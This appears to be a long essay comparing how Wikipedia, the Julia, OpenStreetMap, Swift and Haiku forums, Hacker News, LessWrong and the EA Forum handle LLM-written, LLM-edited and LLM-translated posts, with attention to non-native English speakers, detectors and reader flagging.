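Other language editions make their own rules. German Wikipedia banned LLM-generated articles in February 2026 by a majority of almost two-thirds, but it still allows machine translation and AI help with finding errors, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Spanish Wikipedia prohibits all LLM use, according to a brief secondhand account in RightThisMinute's *Wikipedia Bans AI Generated Content With 2 Exceptions*. If that account is right, a bilingual editor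 may use an LLM to translate an article from Spanish into English but not the reverse, and someone whose first language is Quechua may not use one even to correct their Spanish spelling.

### Julia: "direct" translation and "minor" editing

Unlike encyclopedia articles, forum posts express the writer's own views, and readers can ask what the writer meant. The forum for Julia, a programming language popular in scientific computing, has a one-line rule that begins "Don't post generative AI outputs" and continues in brackets "but direct human language translation and minor editing is ok".

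The moderator who announced the rule in *Updates to the site guidelines, especially regarding gen-AI* called it a rough guideline and said it followed from older ones. The forum already asked members to be concise and to think about what they posted, and LLM output was usually long-winded. Text that could pass as human-written was fine if it was relevant and brief. The moderator also renamed the "Spam" flag "Spam or Generative AI".

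In practice, much depends on how a post sounds to its readers. A translation that sounds natural will pass, but readers may flag an equally honest one that is full of stock LLM phrases, which puts it in the same category as spam.

"Minor editing" caused an argument in May 2026. A non-native English speaker spent more than two hours drafting a policy proposal for Julia's package registry, used AI to sharpen it, and disclosed this. Someone then asked the writer to stop using AI in the discussion. In *Non-native English speakers and the use of language assistance*, the writer argued that a community can't call itself international and expect precise legal and technical arguments in English while refusing non-native speakers help with language and structure.

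One of the critics answered that they had no complaint about the proposal and had objected to a later reply, which appeared within ten minutes and did not address their point. Another member said that nobody minded translation, but that certain users had an LLM generate their replies and then claimed to have used it only to translate. Stack Overflow users could have made the same excuse if the site's ban had allowed rewording.

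The writer's account of the proposal was less clear-cut than the original complaint. They had supplied the main line of thought and invented a key term, but said they could not have produced a reasonable draft in reasonable time without AI. That much help probably goes beyond minor editing. A critic responded that the time it takes to write something is a useful filter, and asked why others should spend time reading a proposal that was not important enough for its author to write.

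The filter is stricter for non-native speakers, however. If a native speaker can write a proposal in one hour and a non-native speaker needs three, the second person must commit three times as much time to meet the same requirement. The critic accepted AI for translation and minor edits, which would reduce the difference but not remove it, because structuring a legal argument in a second language is also slow.

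Another participant in *Non-native English speakers and the use of language assistance* observed that a text often seems especially clear to the person who worked it out with an LLM, while others find it unclear. The author already knows the point and can overlook the padding around it, but other readers have to spend time getting through it.

The argument resumed in September, when a member called for LLM posts to be deleted automatically. In *I don't want to read LLM output*, one user described spending about eight hours with two LLMs on a document that one of them finally wrote. A moderator suggested spending ten more minutes cleaning up the prose for readers. The user replied that they could not really do so, because English was not their native language and they thought the text was well structured and did not see what needed changing.

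### OpenStreetMap: permitted translations that look forbidden

Volunteers around the world build OpenStreetMap, a free online map. A June 2025 policy in the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Etiquette/Moderation Team Guidelines* lets moderators delete posts copied from a chatbot if they "contribute no additional knowledge" or merely clutter the forum. In about August 2026, the moderators wrote in a *Reminder of AI and chatbot policy on the forum* that "AI-generated compositions" were subject to summary deletion, without these conditions. They said they would test texts with Pangram, a commercial detector, but did not mention translation.

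A Korean contributor asked whether people who don't speak English would no longer be able to use LLM translation, and whether contributors would now have to prove that every English post was their own work. This contributor writes posts in Korean and has an LLM translate them to preserve nuances. Readers had often assumed that the LLM had written the posts.

In a Korean-language thread, *OSM 공식 포럼에서의 AI(LLM) 사용에 대하여* ("On the use of AI (LLMs) in the official OSM forum"), a moderator wrote that using an LLM to translate human-written text "is fine and does not violate the chatbot policy", because something a person composed is by definition not a chatbot composition. The reply appeared in English with a Korean translation underneath.

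The contributor acknowledged that the forum's moderators had never warned them or acted against their posts, but other members had been hostile or sarcastic because the posts seemed LLM-written. Members who misunderstood the policy might also report translations as violations, which might lead people already struggling with a language barrier to take part even less. The contributor wanted a definition of permitted use that all members could see and understand.

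The moderators' records are consistent with the first part of this account. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Annual Report of the OSMF Talk-List Moderators* (2026) lists their actions in the year to May 2026, and none concerns AI-written text. However, the list omits spam and routine reminders, and it ends before the moderators announced they would use Pangram.

In an earlier exchange in *AI-Assisted Tagging in OpenStreetMap*, a member criticised a contributor from Georgia for posting chatbot text and remarked on its complete lack of grammatical errors. The member advised the contributor to write in their native language and, if they had to use AI, to use it to translate their own words. An LLM's translation would probably have perfect grammar too, so a contributor who followed this advice could face the same criticism.

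Participants also disagreed about what counts as translation. One person in the Korean thread would allow people to write a text and translate it with AI, but not to ask AI to retell it in another language. The contributor replied that translating between languages as different as Korean and English often means rebuilding sentences. Someone suspicious of AI may see such a free translation as alteration, and Julia's word "direct" would be hard to apply to it. The contributor valued LLMs because users can explain the background and choose a formal or friendly tone, which conventional translation tools handle less well.

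To avoid the problem, some members proposed that everyone write in their own language and let the forum translate. OpenStreetMap's forum runs on Discourse, a widely used forum program with built-in translation. Discourse (2026) reports that an English reader who opens a German post on the company's own forum sees it in English, with no notice that software translated it.

Built-in translation keeps the original on the site, and the writer does not have to handle English. But the Korean contributor considered the translations awkward and often inaccurate. A member defending the contributor said that writers can check a translation they provide themselves, but have no control over the forum's version and may never see it. At worst, the member said, people would argue with them from different translations. Others reported good results from the built-in tool, at least for Polish and German. They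 also noted that many people who generate English with an LLM cannot tell whether it matches what they wanted to say.

### Swift: responsibility in place of a list of exceptions

As of June 2026, the forum for Swift, a programming language that Apple created, had no official LLM policy. In *[Pitch] Narrowed Any*, a moderator expected the coming policy to let people use LLMs for posts if they took personal responsibility for the result. Such a rule would not need to distinguish translation from editing.

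The moderator saw two risks. An LLM can make an unsupported claim sound convincing, and people are more likely to leave such a claim in a draft than to invent it themselves. An LLM can also produce text faster than other people can read it, which can make them give up on the discussion. The moderator therefore thought writers should check LLM text closely for accuracy and length. With that checking, an LLM will probably never save them time, but it might help them write posts they could not have written before. This fits non-native writers well, although the moderator was not writing specifically about language.

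Ordinary members were less permissive in the thread *AI posts on this website*. The most popular reply to the opening question treated translation of a person's own text as the only possible exception, and another member would also accept small corrections to spelling and grammar. Jiaxu Li, a member of one of Swift's working groups, writes an answer first and then has AI translate and refine it. Under a responsibility rule, Li could keep doing this without deciding which changes count as translation and which as refinement.

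### Who can check a translation

Wikipedia's translators need to be skilled in both languages because they work from someone else's text. Forum members who translate their own posts already know what they meant, so they only have to understand the English version. Many people who could not have written that version can understand it. A Julia forum member explained in *I don’t want to read LLM output* that they read academic papers very well but had struggled to publish their own research before LLMs, because they had far more training in reading than in writing.

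Another member agreed that recognising a word is easier than recalling it, but concluded that a writer who relies on recognition would understand the LLM's text without being able to tell how badly it read.

Both can be right, because they concern different faults. A writer with ordinary reading skills will probably notice if "I am not sure this will work" comes out as "this will not work", but may miss that "I would gently encourage you to reconsider" sounds condescending. Errors of meaning mislead readers, but errors of tone are harder for a non-native reader to detect and may do more to make readers hostile.

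Someone who cannot read English at all can't check either kind. Comparing several translations may help, as a member of the forum for the open-source operating system Haiku suggested in *On The Merits Of LLMs*. The writer can also have a second program translate the English back into the original language. This would reveal a missing sentence or a reversed claim, but the second program might smooth over an awkward phrase.

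Native English speakers cannot check a translation's accuracy unless they also read the source language. When Haiku members compared four English translations of a Russian text, one preferred two that sounded more natural but could not judge how close any of the four was to the Russian. A fluent mistranslation would pass this kind of review more easily than a clumsy but accurate translation.

The standard should depend on what happens after a mistake. A forum member can reply "that is not what I meant" and correct the post, so it seems reasonable to let people translate their own posts even if their English is weak. An error in an encyclopedia article may stay there for years, and readers have no author to ask about it. Wikipedia's strict requirement is therefore easier to justify for articles than it would be for conversation.

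Some non-native speakers doubt that the help is necessary. A Korean speaker who uses English as a foreign language argued in the Korean thread that people can communicate well enough in fragmented, incorrect English because they settle the meaning together as they talk. On this view, learners worry too much about perfection, and an LLM can introduce misunderstandings when it infers the context. The argument assumes patient readers, and it is stronger for a quick question about a map than for a policy proposal whose exact wording matters.

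### Posting the original text beside the translation

Haiku's guidelines forbid content generated by LLMs "or similar tools" and make no explicit exception for translation. Forum members discussing whether to allow LLM translation considered asking people to post their original text as well. Supporters of this idea argued in *On The Merits Of LLMs* that readers who know the original language could then catch mistranslations. They added that moderators could judge an apparently offensive post by what its author meant, and that authors could work out later what a garbled translation was supposed to say.

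A Haiku developer thought that posting both the original and a translation would make matters worse. Some people would read only the original, others only the translation, and few could compare them, so members would have different ideas of what the author had said. A dishonest author could even make the two versions differ on purpose. The developer preferred that everyone read the same text and that the author correct misunderstandings as they arose, as people do when they write poor English unaided.

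The non-native writer on the Julia forum went further than the supporters at Haiku, proposing that in difficult cases the original should be the authoritative text and the English translation the shared version for discussion. This would stop critics from holding a writer to a phrase the translator had chosen. But in a policy debate, most participants would be discussing a translation of a document they could not read. If the two versions differed, they might learn only afterwards that they had agreed to something else.

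A modest version of the practice avoids most of these objections. People discuss the English text, with the original below it or behind a link, and consult the original only when something seems wrong or offensive. If the author then wants to change the meaning, they correct the English openly. This takes the writer almost no extra work, since the original already exists, and any reader can run it through a different translator. It works less well as a compulsory rule, because someone who thinks partly in English may have no complete original to post.

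The original is weaker evidence of who wrote the text. A Korean version beside the English makes it more plausible that a person wrote the post and used the LLM only to translate it, which might soften some of the hostility the OpenStreetMap contributor described. But a Haiku member pointed out that LLMs can generate text in people's native languages too. Someone who wanted to disguise a generated post could ask for both versions.

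## Hacker News: enforcement by reader flags

Hacker News is a discussion site for programmers and people interested in startups. Users post links to articles or write about their own work, and other users comment. The site's rule on LLMs has no exception for copyediting or translation, unlike the rules of English Wikipedia and the Julia forum. Daniel Gackle, who moderates the site under the username dang, argues that banning AI editing protects people who are unsure of their English.

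### The rule of March 2026

Hacker News added this wording to its guidelines in March 2026: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." The user usefulposter announced the change to other users in the thread *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, which had 4,102 points and 1,582 comments after about a day.

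Hacker News banned generated comments long before it added the ban to its guidelines. In August 2025, dang wrote that the site had never allowed them, even before ChatGPT. He was reluctant to add the ban to the guidelines because the existing rules arguably implied it, the technology was changing quickly, and users were handling the problem fairly well on their own.

AI editing had been less settled. A month earlier, dang had cited a non-native speaker using an LLM to fix their English as one of the "nuances yet to be worked out". He already thought the site would be better off with the person's original wording, but said a nervous newcomer couldn't know that.

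The new wording does not define "AI-edited". One user, edanm, asked whether getting synonyms for a word from an AI would count. In his reply to the March thread, dang did not define the term either. He said most of the guidelines have grey areas, that moderators deliberately avoid making them precise, and that this one needs to be applied "cautiously and with care". This may reassure regular users who know how the moderators work, but a newcomer who reads only the guideline will see a ban with no exceptions.

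### What a flag does

Readers can downvote or flag a comment they suspect was written with AI. Downvotes make a comment's text fade. According to the Hacker News FAQ, users can downvote comments once they have enough karma, which is roughly the upvotes on their posts minus the downvotes. Submitted articles can't be downvoted, so a reader who wants to push one down has to flag it.

Once users have about 30 karma, they can flag any post they think doesn't belong on the site. *An Update on Hacker News*, from the site's owner, the start-up investor Y Combinator, describes this threshold as low enough for nearly everyone. In 2016, dang explained that flags make a story more likely to fall in the rankings, and that enough of them will "kill" it. The software then closes the story to new comments and hides it from everyone except users who have chosen to see dead posts.

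Users can vouch for a dead post, which Y Combinator's *two hn announcements* calls the inverse of flagging, and the post reappears if enough people do. Moderators can also turn off unfair flags, and they take flagging or vouching rights away from people who misuse them. A newcomer whose comment disappears lacks the karma to vouch, so they depend on a moderator or on established users who look at dead posts to restore it.

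The site's software also hides comments. In a July 2026 thread, a user complained that thoughtful comments were disappearing because they went against the prevailing opinion. dang replied that many of them had probably been hidden because the software classified them as AI-generated. The user then gave an example, and dang said that this one had nothing to do with AI. Even an experienced reader may therefore be unable to tell why a comment was hidden.

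Hacker News has not published an error rate for this software. It could estimate one as Stack Exchange did, by testing the software on comments posted before ChatGPT's release. Separate results for known non-native speakers would show whether the software makes more errors on their comments.

The moderators accept that they will make mistakes. In mid-2026, dang told a user whose posts the site had classified as AI-generated that it was "impossible to know for sure". He said the moderators had to use imperfect measures anyway because the site was being inundated and its users felt strongly about it.

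He later estimated that when moderators e-mailed people to ask whether an LLM was involved, roughly 90% admitted it and said they hadn't known about the rule. He based this on many dozens of exchanges, perhaps hundreds. Most of the others had used a grammar checker, translation program or similar tool that left traces of an LLM in their text. Very few insisted that they had written everything themselves, and dang was sure that some of those were telling the truth.

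He called these "gut-feeling numbers". They leave out anyone who gave up on the site without writing to the moderators, and they don't measure how often ordinary readers are wrong when they suspect someone of using AI. But they suggest that many of the people caught by the rule didn't mean to break it. Someone who runs a comment through a grammar checker may not think of this as AI editing.

### Why the site discourages public accusations

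In 2025, dang told users that they were welcome to downvote or flag comments they thought an LLM had generated, but that "calling out" the writer was more of a grey area because there were many ways to get it wrong and break the guidelines. The guidelines prohibit announcing that one has flagged something and insinuating that other users are shills or foreign agents. They describe such insinuations as usually mistaken, and users who are worried are supposed to e-mail the moderators instead. The guidelines do not mention accusations of LLM use, but the same reasoning applies.

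By July 2026, he considered accusations of posting generated text impossible to moderate consistently. A correct accusation defends the community against such text, but a mistaken one is a public attack on a sincere person, which the site forbids. Neither the accuser nor the moderator has the information to tell which it is.

An exchange in the same July thread shows how hard it is for people accused of using AI to clear their name. A user called jorvi complained of being heavily downvoted for pointing out blatant AI comments. Another user, minimaxir, searched jorvi's history for an example and found an accusation against a comment that, in minimaxir's view, had none of the common signs of AI writing. The accused person had replied that it was not AI and that they weren't sure how to feel about having their writing style called out. jorvi saw no reason to believe the denial. A denial alone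 can't show whether a comment was written with AI, because a dishonest writer would deny it too.

Some users think accusations of LLM writing have become a habit. In May 2026, shantnutiwari complained in *How do we handle the rise of low quality "This is LLM" comments?* that "This is LLM" had come to mean "I don't like this article". The accusation often gets a few upvotes, and anyone who makes it often enough will sometimes be right.

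Flagging spares the writer this public argument. Moderators can see who flagged a post, but other users can't. When a user proposed publishing the names, dang refused because doing so would give "ammunition" to people who like to go after others. But a flag comes without an explanation. A non-native speaker whose post is hidden by flags may not know what to change, because readers could have disliked the topic, found the English hard to follow or suspected an LLM.

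### Articles and the plan to ask for reasons

The rule covers what people write on Hacker News itself. As of July 2026, no equivalent rule covered the articles they link to, although dang thought that most users did not want to read AI-generated ones, or at least thought less of them. Users often flag such articles anyway. To answer authors who e-mail to ask why their articles were flagged, dang keeps a list of readers' complaints about AI writing to send them.

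When a user asked why the site treated AI-generated articles and comments differently, he admitted that he had no good answer yet, except that they were "two very different spheres". Elsewhere in the thread he recalled AI-generated articles that had led to quite good discussions, and said that the site wanted the most interesting threads. This suggests that the rules differ because a generated article can still start a discussion worth reading, since people can add their own knowledge or correct its errors. If the comments are generated too, little conversation between humans is left.

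Another user, grayclhn, thought that AI-written articles also damaged discussion. When a document contains a mistake, readers normally want to know whether the author misunderstood something. If an LLM wrote it, the author may understand the subject well but have proofread carelessly, so readers don't know what kind of feedback would help. This objection is weaker when the author joins the discussion and can answer questions.

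In the same thread, dang said the moderators would probably add a step asking people why they had flagged a post, with choices such as spam, off-topic and suspected AI text. He had no firm schedule, and by late November 2026 there was no public sign that the site had added the step.

One user pointed out that if "AI-generated" became an official reason for flagging an article, AI-generated articles would presumably be against the rules. The moderator agreed, but didn't know yet whether he wanted that. He was also unsure how useful flag reasons would be. He had thought that many flags for the same reason would be a more precise signal than flags in general, but said the argument seemed weaker once he had written it out.

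Another user, tptacek, supported a short fixed list of reasons because it might discourage people from flagging stories they merely disliked. But a reader who dislikes an article could still choose "AI-generated" from the list, and nobody could prove them wrong. The change would help writers most if the site told them which reason readers had given, but the July proposal did not include this.

### The argument that the ban protects non-native writers

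In March 2026, dang argued that including "AI-edited" in the rule protects the writer, whereas most arguments for banning AI text are about protecting readers or volunteers. He said that people worried about their English use ChatGPT to fix a comment's grammar and spelling, without realising how badly readers will react. He had seen many of them get "flamed", or attacked by other users, and did not want vulnerable people to be punished for trying to improve their contributions. He thought the same applied to disabled users, though for different reasons.

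The harm he describes begins with the traces an LLM leaves in a text. He wrote in July that once readers think they recognise these traces, they put the writing in a "low-status bucket", whatever the author has to say. He thinks readers are getting better at recognising LLM phrasing, and LLMs are getting better at avoiding it. He told the user whose posts the site had classified as AI-generated that, for now, it didn't seem possible to run text through an LLM without leaving traces.

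He believes people would do better to post their own English, mistakes included. In another July comment, dang said he had been telling people who email him that "mistakes are rapidly becoming a sign of authenticity".

In his view, translation does not solve the problem. Based on what the moderators were seeing, he called the common assumption that machine-translated text belongs in a different category from LLM-edited text "completely wrong". Readers also mistook the Korean OpenStreetMap contributor's translated posts for generated ones, even though the rules allowed translation. Readers see only the English and react to its phrasing without knowing what the writer started with.

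This is a serious argument and, unlike the usual defence of bans, it considers the interests of non-native writers. But it works only if people know about the rule before they post. By his own estimate, about 90% of those the moderators contacted admitted using an LLM and said they had not known it was forbidden, so they learned of the rule too late for it to prevent the harm.

The argument also doesn't require a ban. The site could warn nervous writers with a notice beside the comment box, saying that readers react badly to AI-edited text and that imperfect English is welcome, and let them decide. A ban gives moderators something to point to when they explain what the site is for, which is dang's general reason for listing rules in the guidelines, but hostile readers can point to the ban too.

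### Edits that nobody notices

BeetleB, a user who replied to dang in March, questioned whether readers usually notice AI editing. BeetleB uses an LLM to catch grammar and spelling mistakes, but types everything by hand instead of pasting in the LLM's text. Nobody notices when this works well, so the comments that moderators recognise as AI-edited could be a small minority of those edited with an LLM's help. BeetleB asked the site not to punish the careful majority for what the others do.

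The moderators' e-mail exchanges can't refute this objection, because they involve only people whose writing had already aroused suspicion. Suppose 1,000 people have an LLM correct their comments and readers notice 50 of them. The moderators would hear about many of the 50 and none of the other 950, and could easily conclude that AI editing always shows. Nobody knows the real proportions. Readers probably notice light editing less often than dang suggests, but non-native writers may benefit less from this than BeetleB does. Someone who doesn't know English well may accept an artificial-sounding suggestion because it looks more correct than their own sentence, while a fluent writer can reject it.

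It is also unclear how forgiving readers are of mistakes. One user in the July thread, johnfn, thinks less of an author whose essay is full of grammatical errors, and considers the signs of LLM writing "exactly the same as grammatical errors, but worse". This supports the advice to post one's own English, though errors still count against the writer. Another user, ChrisMarshallNY, would rather read AI "slop" than some of the unedited writing people post. Writers who occasionally leave out "a" or "the" can probably follow dang's advice safely, but it is riskier for people whose errors make their point hard to understand.

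Mistakes are also a poor test of honesty. A non-native speaker who has spent years perfecting their English will make few, and someone who wants to disguise a generated comment can ask an LLM to add some. If readers come to expect mistakes from non-native speakers, they may become more suspicious of those who write fluently.

Several users said the rule took away a tool that people need. In the March thread, edanm thought AI editing was especially valuable for non-native speakers, but found the rule more acceptable after dang explained it. In July, supermatt described generative AI as an accessibility tool that lets people publish work that would otherwise not exist, and feared that a flag for AI text would reinforce readers' prejudice against it. Some replies were blunt, and one user told supermatt that they did not want to read writing by people who were unable to write.

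The rule is hardest on people who can read English but can barely write it. One user suggested that they write in their own language and let readers translate, but Hacker News requires posts in English, and dang does not regard machine translation as a safe alternative to AI editing. If moderators applied the rule strictly, these people could take part only with another person's help.

### An author whom the moderators helped

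On 9 July 2026, the most popular thread on Hacker News was about a project by vforno, a non-native English speaker. In *Getting GLM 5.2 running on my slow computer*, vforno describes being impressed by GLM 5.2, an LLM, and wondering whether it would run on an ordinary computer without using up all the memory. With help from AI agents, vforno converted the model to a more compact number format and tested whether this made its answers worse. The post eventually received 937 points.

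A few days later, dang used this case in an argument with a user called sph, who wanted people to stop using non-native speakers as an excuse for LLM writing. sph said that non-native speakers had learned English for decades by trying and making mistakes. dang replied that this would mean people had to improve their English before they could post their work. He wanted the site to be the most intellectually interesting one, "not the most-English site". He said vforno's work was obviously excellent, but he didn't think the post would have succeeded if the moderators hadn't helped put it into a form that users could appreciate.

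He did not say what that help was, so it may have concerned the presentation as much as the language. The published text isn't polished English. One sentence reads, "How it responds in int4 and whether the quality is maintained or not." Readers still made it the top story, which supports his claim that they will accept imperfect English when the work is interesting. The project's use of AI agents didn't put them off either, but the rule concerns the text that people post, not the projects they write about.

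However, the case also shows that telling people to post what they wrote is not always enough. In July 2025, dang had said that non-native speakers "nearly always do just fine" on the site. A year later, his best example of a successful non-native author was someone he thought would have failed without help. Because that help came from a person, the text may have avoided the phrases that make readers suspicious, but the author still received some of the help that other people seek from an LLM.

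Another user, otterley, objected that non-native speakers had managed to publish their work before LLMs existed, perhaps with help from other people. In reply, dang asked whether the site should automatically exclude people who have something valuable to contribute but whose English isn't good enough, or who believe it isn't. A third user, girvo, thought these people should be included, but saw more humanity in a machine translation of a person's own words than in technical writing produced with an LLM.

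Help from moderators works well for an author with a finished project and time to exchange e-mails before posting it. But the guideline covers comments, where such help is much less practical. Someone who wants to correct a technical claim in a busy thread needs help with three sentences within the hour, and a site already inundated with posts can't offer that to everyone who might ask.

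## LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum: marking AI-written text

LessWrong is a forum for long essays on reasoning and artificial intelligence. The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum serves a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. Hacker News bans AI-edited comments, but these two forums accept AI-written text in posts as long as readers can tell it is there. LessWrong requires authors to put AI-written passages in marked blocks. The EA Forum runs each post through a detector and labels the post as a whole.

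### LessWrong's 2025 rule

LessWrong adopted its first rule in 2025, when more and more posts and comments seemed at least partly LLM-written. Authors could use an LLM as a writing assistant if they added significant value to its text and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guideline, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words, leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Other AI text could go in a labelled collapsible section if the post made sense without it.

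A 1,500-word post therefore needed half an hour's work. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read 50 words five times in one minute, but someone who reads English at half that speed can read them only two or three times. Moderators could see a post's style but had no obvious way to check how long its author had spent on it.

When LessWrong's moderators announced a new rule in March 2026, they admitted that the style condition had amounted to "a de-facto ban on LLM use". An author could meet every other condition and still fail because the text sounded like ChatGPT. The moderators had enforced the condition mostly consistently against new users and "very inconsistently" against existing ones. Much of this difference is probably because they review a newcomer's first post or comment, while most established users publish without review.

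LessWrong also added a note barring first-time writers from using any AI text in their submissions, so newcomers who wanted AI help with their English had less freedom to use it than other writers.

One non-native speaker described the effect in *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?* The writer had drafted a comment about why people idealise foreign cultures and asked an LLM to check the grammar and phrasing. LessWrong removed the comment as LLM-generated. The 2025 rule prohibited "lightly-edited LLM content", which means text that an LLM wrote and a person then touched up. Here the person had written the text and the LLM had touched it up, but the finished comment didn't show that.

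Later, the writer would draft a text, have an LLM check it, and then remove whatever sounded too smooth, sometimes putting non-native quirks back in to avoid suspicion. This made the English worse without improving the ideas. A professional editor replied that slightly broken English bothered them less than LLM-sounding prose, and suggested asking the LLM only to fix typos.

Under the rule, LessWrong could also reject writing by people who had not used an LLM. Laing, a regular on the EA Forum, had a first LessWrong comment, about a study of the sleep aid melatonin, rejected as AI-written, although Laing had never used an LLM even to edit a forum comment. Laing reread the comment paragraph by paragraph and conceded that the opening sentence was bland enough to be an LLM's, but thought much of the rest was too blunt or clumsy. Laing could not tell whether software or a moderator had rejected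 it.

LessWrong's standard notice to newcomers includes a reason for rejection headed "Not obviously not Language Model". LessWrong can therefore reject a newcomer's text because it isn't clearly human-written, even if nobody has concluded that an LLM wrote it.

### The March 2026 rule

The new rule dropped the conditions on time and style. It instead defines "LLM output" and requires authors to put it in marked blocks. LessWrong divides texts as follows.

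| LLM output | Not LLM output |
|---|---|
| Text that an LLM wrote entirely | A person's text that an LLM lightly edited |
| A person's text that an LLM substantially edited | A person's text that uses facts, arguments or examples found with an LLM's help |
| An LLM's text that a person edited | Computer code |

The rule's effect on non-native writers depends largely on the word "substantially", which the moderators explained in a footnote as "We'll know it when we see it." In the comments on LessWrong, the moderator Oliver Habryka was more specific, saying that changing a fairly small number of individual sentences is light editing, while rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs is not. This leaves it unclear whether an LLM may correct articles and prepositions in 30 of a post's 40 sentences, since that changes many sentences but rewrites none. As with Wikipedia's copyediting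 exception, the people who need the most corrections have the most reason to doubt that the rule allows those corrections.

An author can avoid the problem by asking an LLM for suggestions and making the changes by hand. One moderator thought that people who didn't do this for serious writing were arguably making a mistake. However, text stops counting as human-written if its author "borrows language" from the LLM, which the moderators said meant whole phrases, not single terms or useful concepts. A fluent writer can put the LLM's point in different words, but someone with less English may not know another natural way to say it.

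The rule does not mention translation, and its definition leaves open whether LLM-translated posts are covered, because they have a human author but an LLM's wording. One commenter who would have liked to ban LLM-assisted writing altogether was willing to consider an exception for translation.

The blocks use a different typeface and name the model at the top. LessWrong's announcement contained a block written by Claude, and many readers had trouble seeing it. Some thought only the paragraph beside the model's name was AI-written. Another reader had tried a similar change of typeface on his own website and often failed to notice it himself.

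Habryka had deliberately made the blocks unobtrusive because he feared that conspicuous ones would discourage people from marking AI text, or from using AI at all. Raemon, a moderator who was more worried about AI text's effect on the site's culture, would have made the blocks look like quotations. Readers learn little from a block they overlook, but a conspicuous one may put them off reading the author's work. One commenter joked that subtle blocks were good because authors would use them readily, letting him know whom to ignore.

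The same announcement ended the lighter treatment of established users. Software now rejects their posts too if the unmarked text scores above a threshold on an LLM detector, and the moderators planned to lower that threshold. This is fairer to newcomers, as one of them remarked, but it also exposes more people to mistaken rejections.

Marked blocks are of little use to a newcomer who needs extensive help with English. An unmarked post that an LLM has substantially edited breaks the rule, and the detector may reject it. The moderators say they are unlikely to approve a newcomer's post that is mostly in blocks. Established users can publish such a post and see how readers respond, so marked blocks are most available to people who have already shown that they can write for the site.

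### The argument that LLM text is not testimony

LessWrong's moderators based the new rule largely on *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay by site user TsviBT (2025). TsviBT argues that people read each other's words partly to learn what the writer thinks, and that LLM text, at least as of 2025, does not have that kind of thinking behind it. It therefore cannot serve the same purpose in a conversation as a person's words, and TsviBT concludes that nobody should share it as though a person had written it.

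Two identical texts can affect readers differently depending on who wrote them. Readers ask the author what a claim means, see whether it turns out to be right, and trust that person more or less next time. They may also discover that three people repeating a claim all heard it from a fourth. Suppose someone posts that a medical trial was badly run, and readers ask what went wrong. An author who has studied the trial can explain, but one who let an LLM's sentence stand may have no answer.

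LessWrong's moderators adopted the conclusion without relying on the claim that LLMs lack thoughts. Their argument requires only that someone or something other than the poster produced the words, so it still applies as LLMs improve. Even if a future model has beliefs, a post it writes will report the model's beliefs, not the poster's.

Editing can cause the same problem. The moderators warned that LLMs rephrase sentences, add qualifiers and swap words in ways that change the meaning, often without the author noticing. For example, a rewritten sentence may state as fact something the author only suspected.

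The argument is stronger for some texts than for others. A commenter on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* compared a number that disproves a mathematical conjecture with a collection of war veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. Anyone can check the number, so it is just as valuable if an LLM found it, but the accounts are worthless if an LLM made them up. Most posts on either forum mix claims that readers can check with claims they have to take on trust.

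The same commenter discussed a post that a user called Buck had written with Claude. The post included personal statements, such as one about spending a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager. Buck published his earlier draft, which contained, word for word, the two statements the commenter had picked out. They were honest testimony even though Claude had helped write the post, but readers could not have known this from the final version.

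Others asked why the objection should apply only to LLMs, since a human ghostwriter also writes words that someone else presents as their own. Another commenter on the essay thought nearly the same criticism applied to ghostwriters, but that they had always been too expensive to cause a problem on this scale. The comparison is fair, but it is as much an argument against undisclosed ghostwriting as for undisclosed LLM use.

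TsviBT accepts that the objection weakens the more an author changes the LLM's text. It should be weaker still when the author wrote the original and the LLM only put it into better English, because the author already held the beliefs it expresses. Courts accept testimony through an interpreter for this reason. The comparison works only if the LLM is faithful to the original, and an author with limited English may not notice a qualifier it added. Still, the argument better supports requiring authors to check translations than treating translated posts like generated ones.

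### Neel Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, who researches the internal workings of AI models, told LessWrong's moderators that the definition seemed to cover his own posts. He often dictates a rough draft and gives the recording to Gemini, Google's LLM, with samples of his earlier writing and instructions to keep his voice. He then edits the result until he is happy with it. It seemed to him that this counted as LLM text edited by a person, so the entire post would have to go in a block.

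He listed four of his widely read posts that had involved substantial LLM help. He said that if he had had to mark them as AI-written, he would have broken the rule or published them on a personal blog. He thought the rule treated many kinds of assistance alike, however much work the author had done, and that readers would take a block as a sign of low quality. He would have preferred a tag that let authors choose among several levels.

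A moderator replied that a tag saying a post was half AI-written would not achieve the purpose of the rule. LessWrong posts often contain phrases such as "I was surprised by X", and readers could not know from the tag whether the author had really been surprised. Nanda then proposed stating instead that he stood by the content as much as if he had written it himself. He said he would cut any false testimony the LLM had added.

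This was close to the standard the moderator had in mind, but he had been surprised by how badly people judged whether they met it. Experienced users misjudged this too, though less often than new ones. He offered to let authors who had used heavy AI editing contact the moderators before publishing. If the moderators agreed that the author stood behind the text, they could let the author leave out the blocks. He acknowledged that this would be a nuisance.

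Habryka resolved Nanda's case by treating transcription as a completely different use, which he had not thought of when writing the policy. He said a post needed no block if the editing after transcription was light, and that an LLM could also suggest moving sections around. He added that none of the four posts set off his sense for AI "slop", and another moderator reported that all four had scored 0.0 on the site's detector. Nanda said he would be reasonably happy if the policy covered text "written or dictated by a human", as long as his level of editing counted as light.

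The outcome seems right, but the moderators used three tests to reach it. They asked how Nanda had produced the posts, whether he stood by them, and whether they sounded like AI. These tests can give different results. A non-native writer may dictate every idea and stand by every sentence, but still end up with a text that sounds like an LLM because they can't tell which phrases sound like one. Nanda edits until the text sounds like him, which requires the fluency that such a writer lacks.

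Another user in the discussion also dictated drafts, had Claude tidy the transcripts, and had finished two-thirds of a long series of posts this way. The user noticed nothing wrong at first, but later found the results "basically useless" and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand, blaming the dictation for leaving too much unexplained. Although the problem was poor explanation rather than false testimony, it supports the moderators' view that authors can misjudge text produced this way.

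### Judging origin or quality

Some critics think both forums should judge a post by its quality, not by how it was written. On the EA Forum, midtermist12 accepts that readers may stop reading a text that sounds like AI, since this is a useful warning of poor content. But midtermist12 calls it "essentially pure prejudice" for readers who have read and evaluated a text to rate it lower because of how it was produced. In a February 2026 discussion, *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?*, Michael St Jules leaned towards allowing fully AI-written posts and reassessing after seeing the results.

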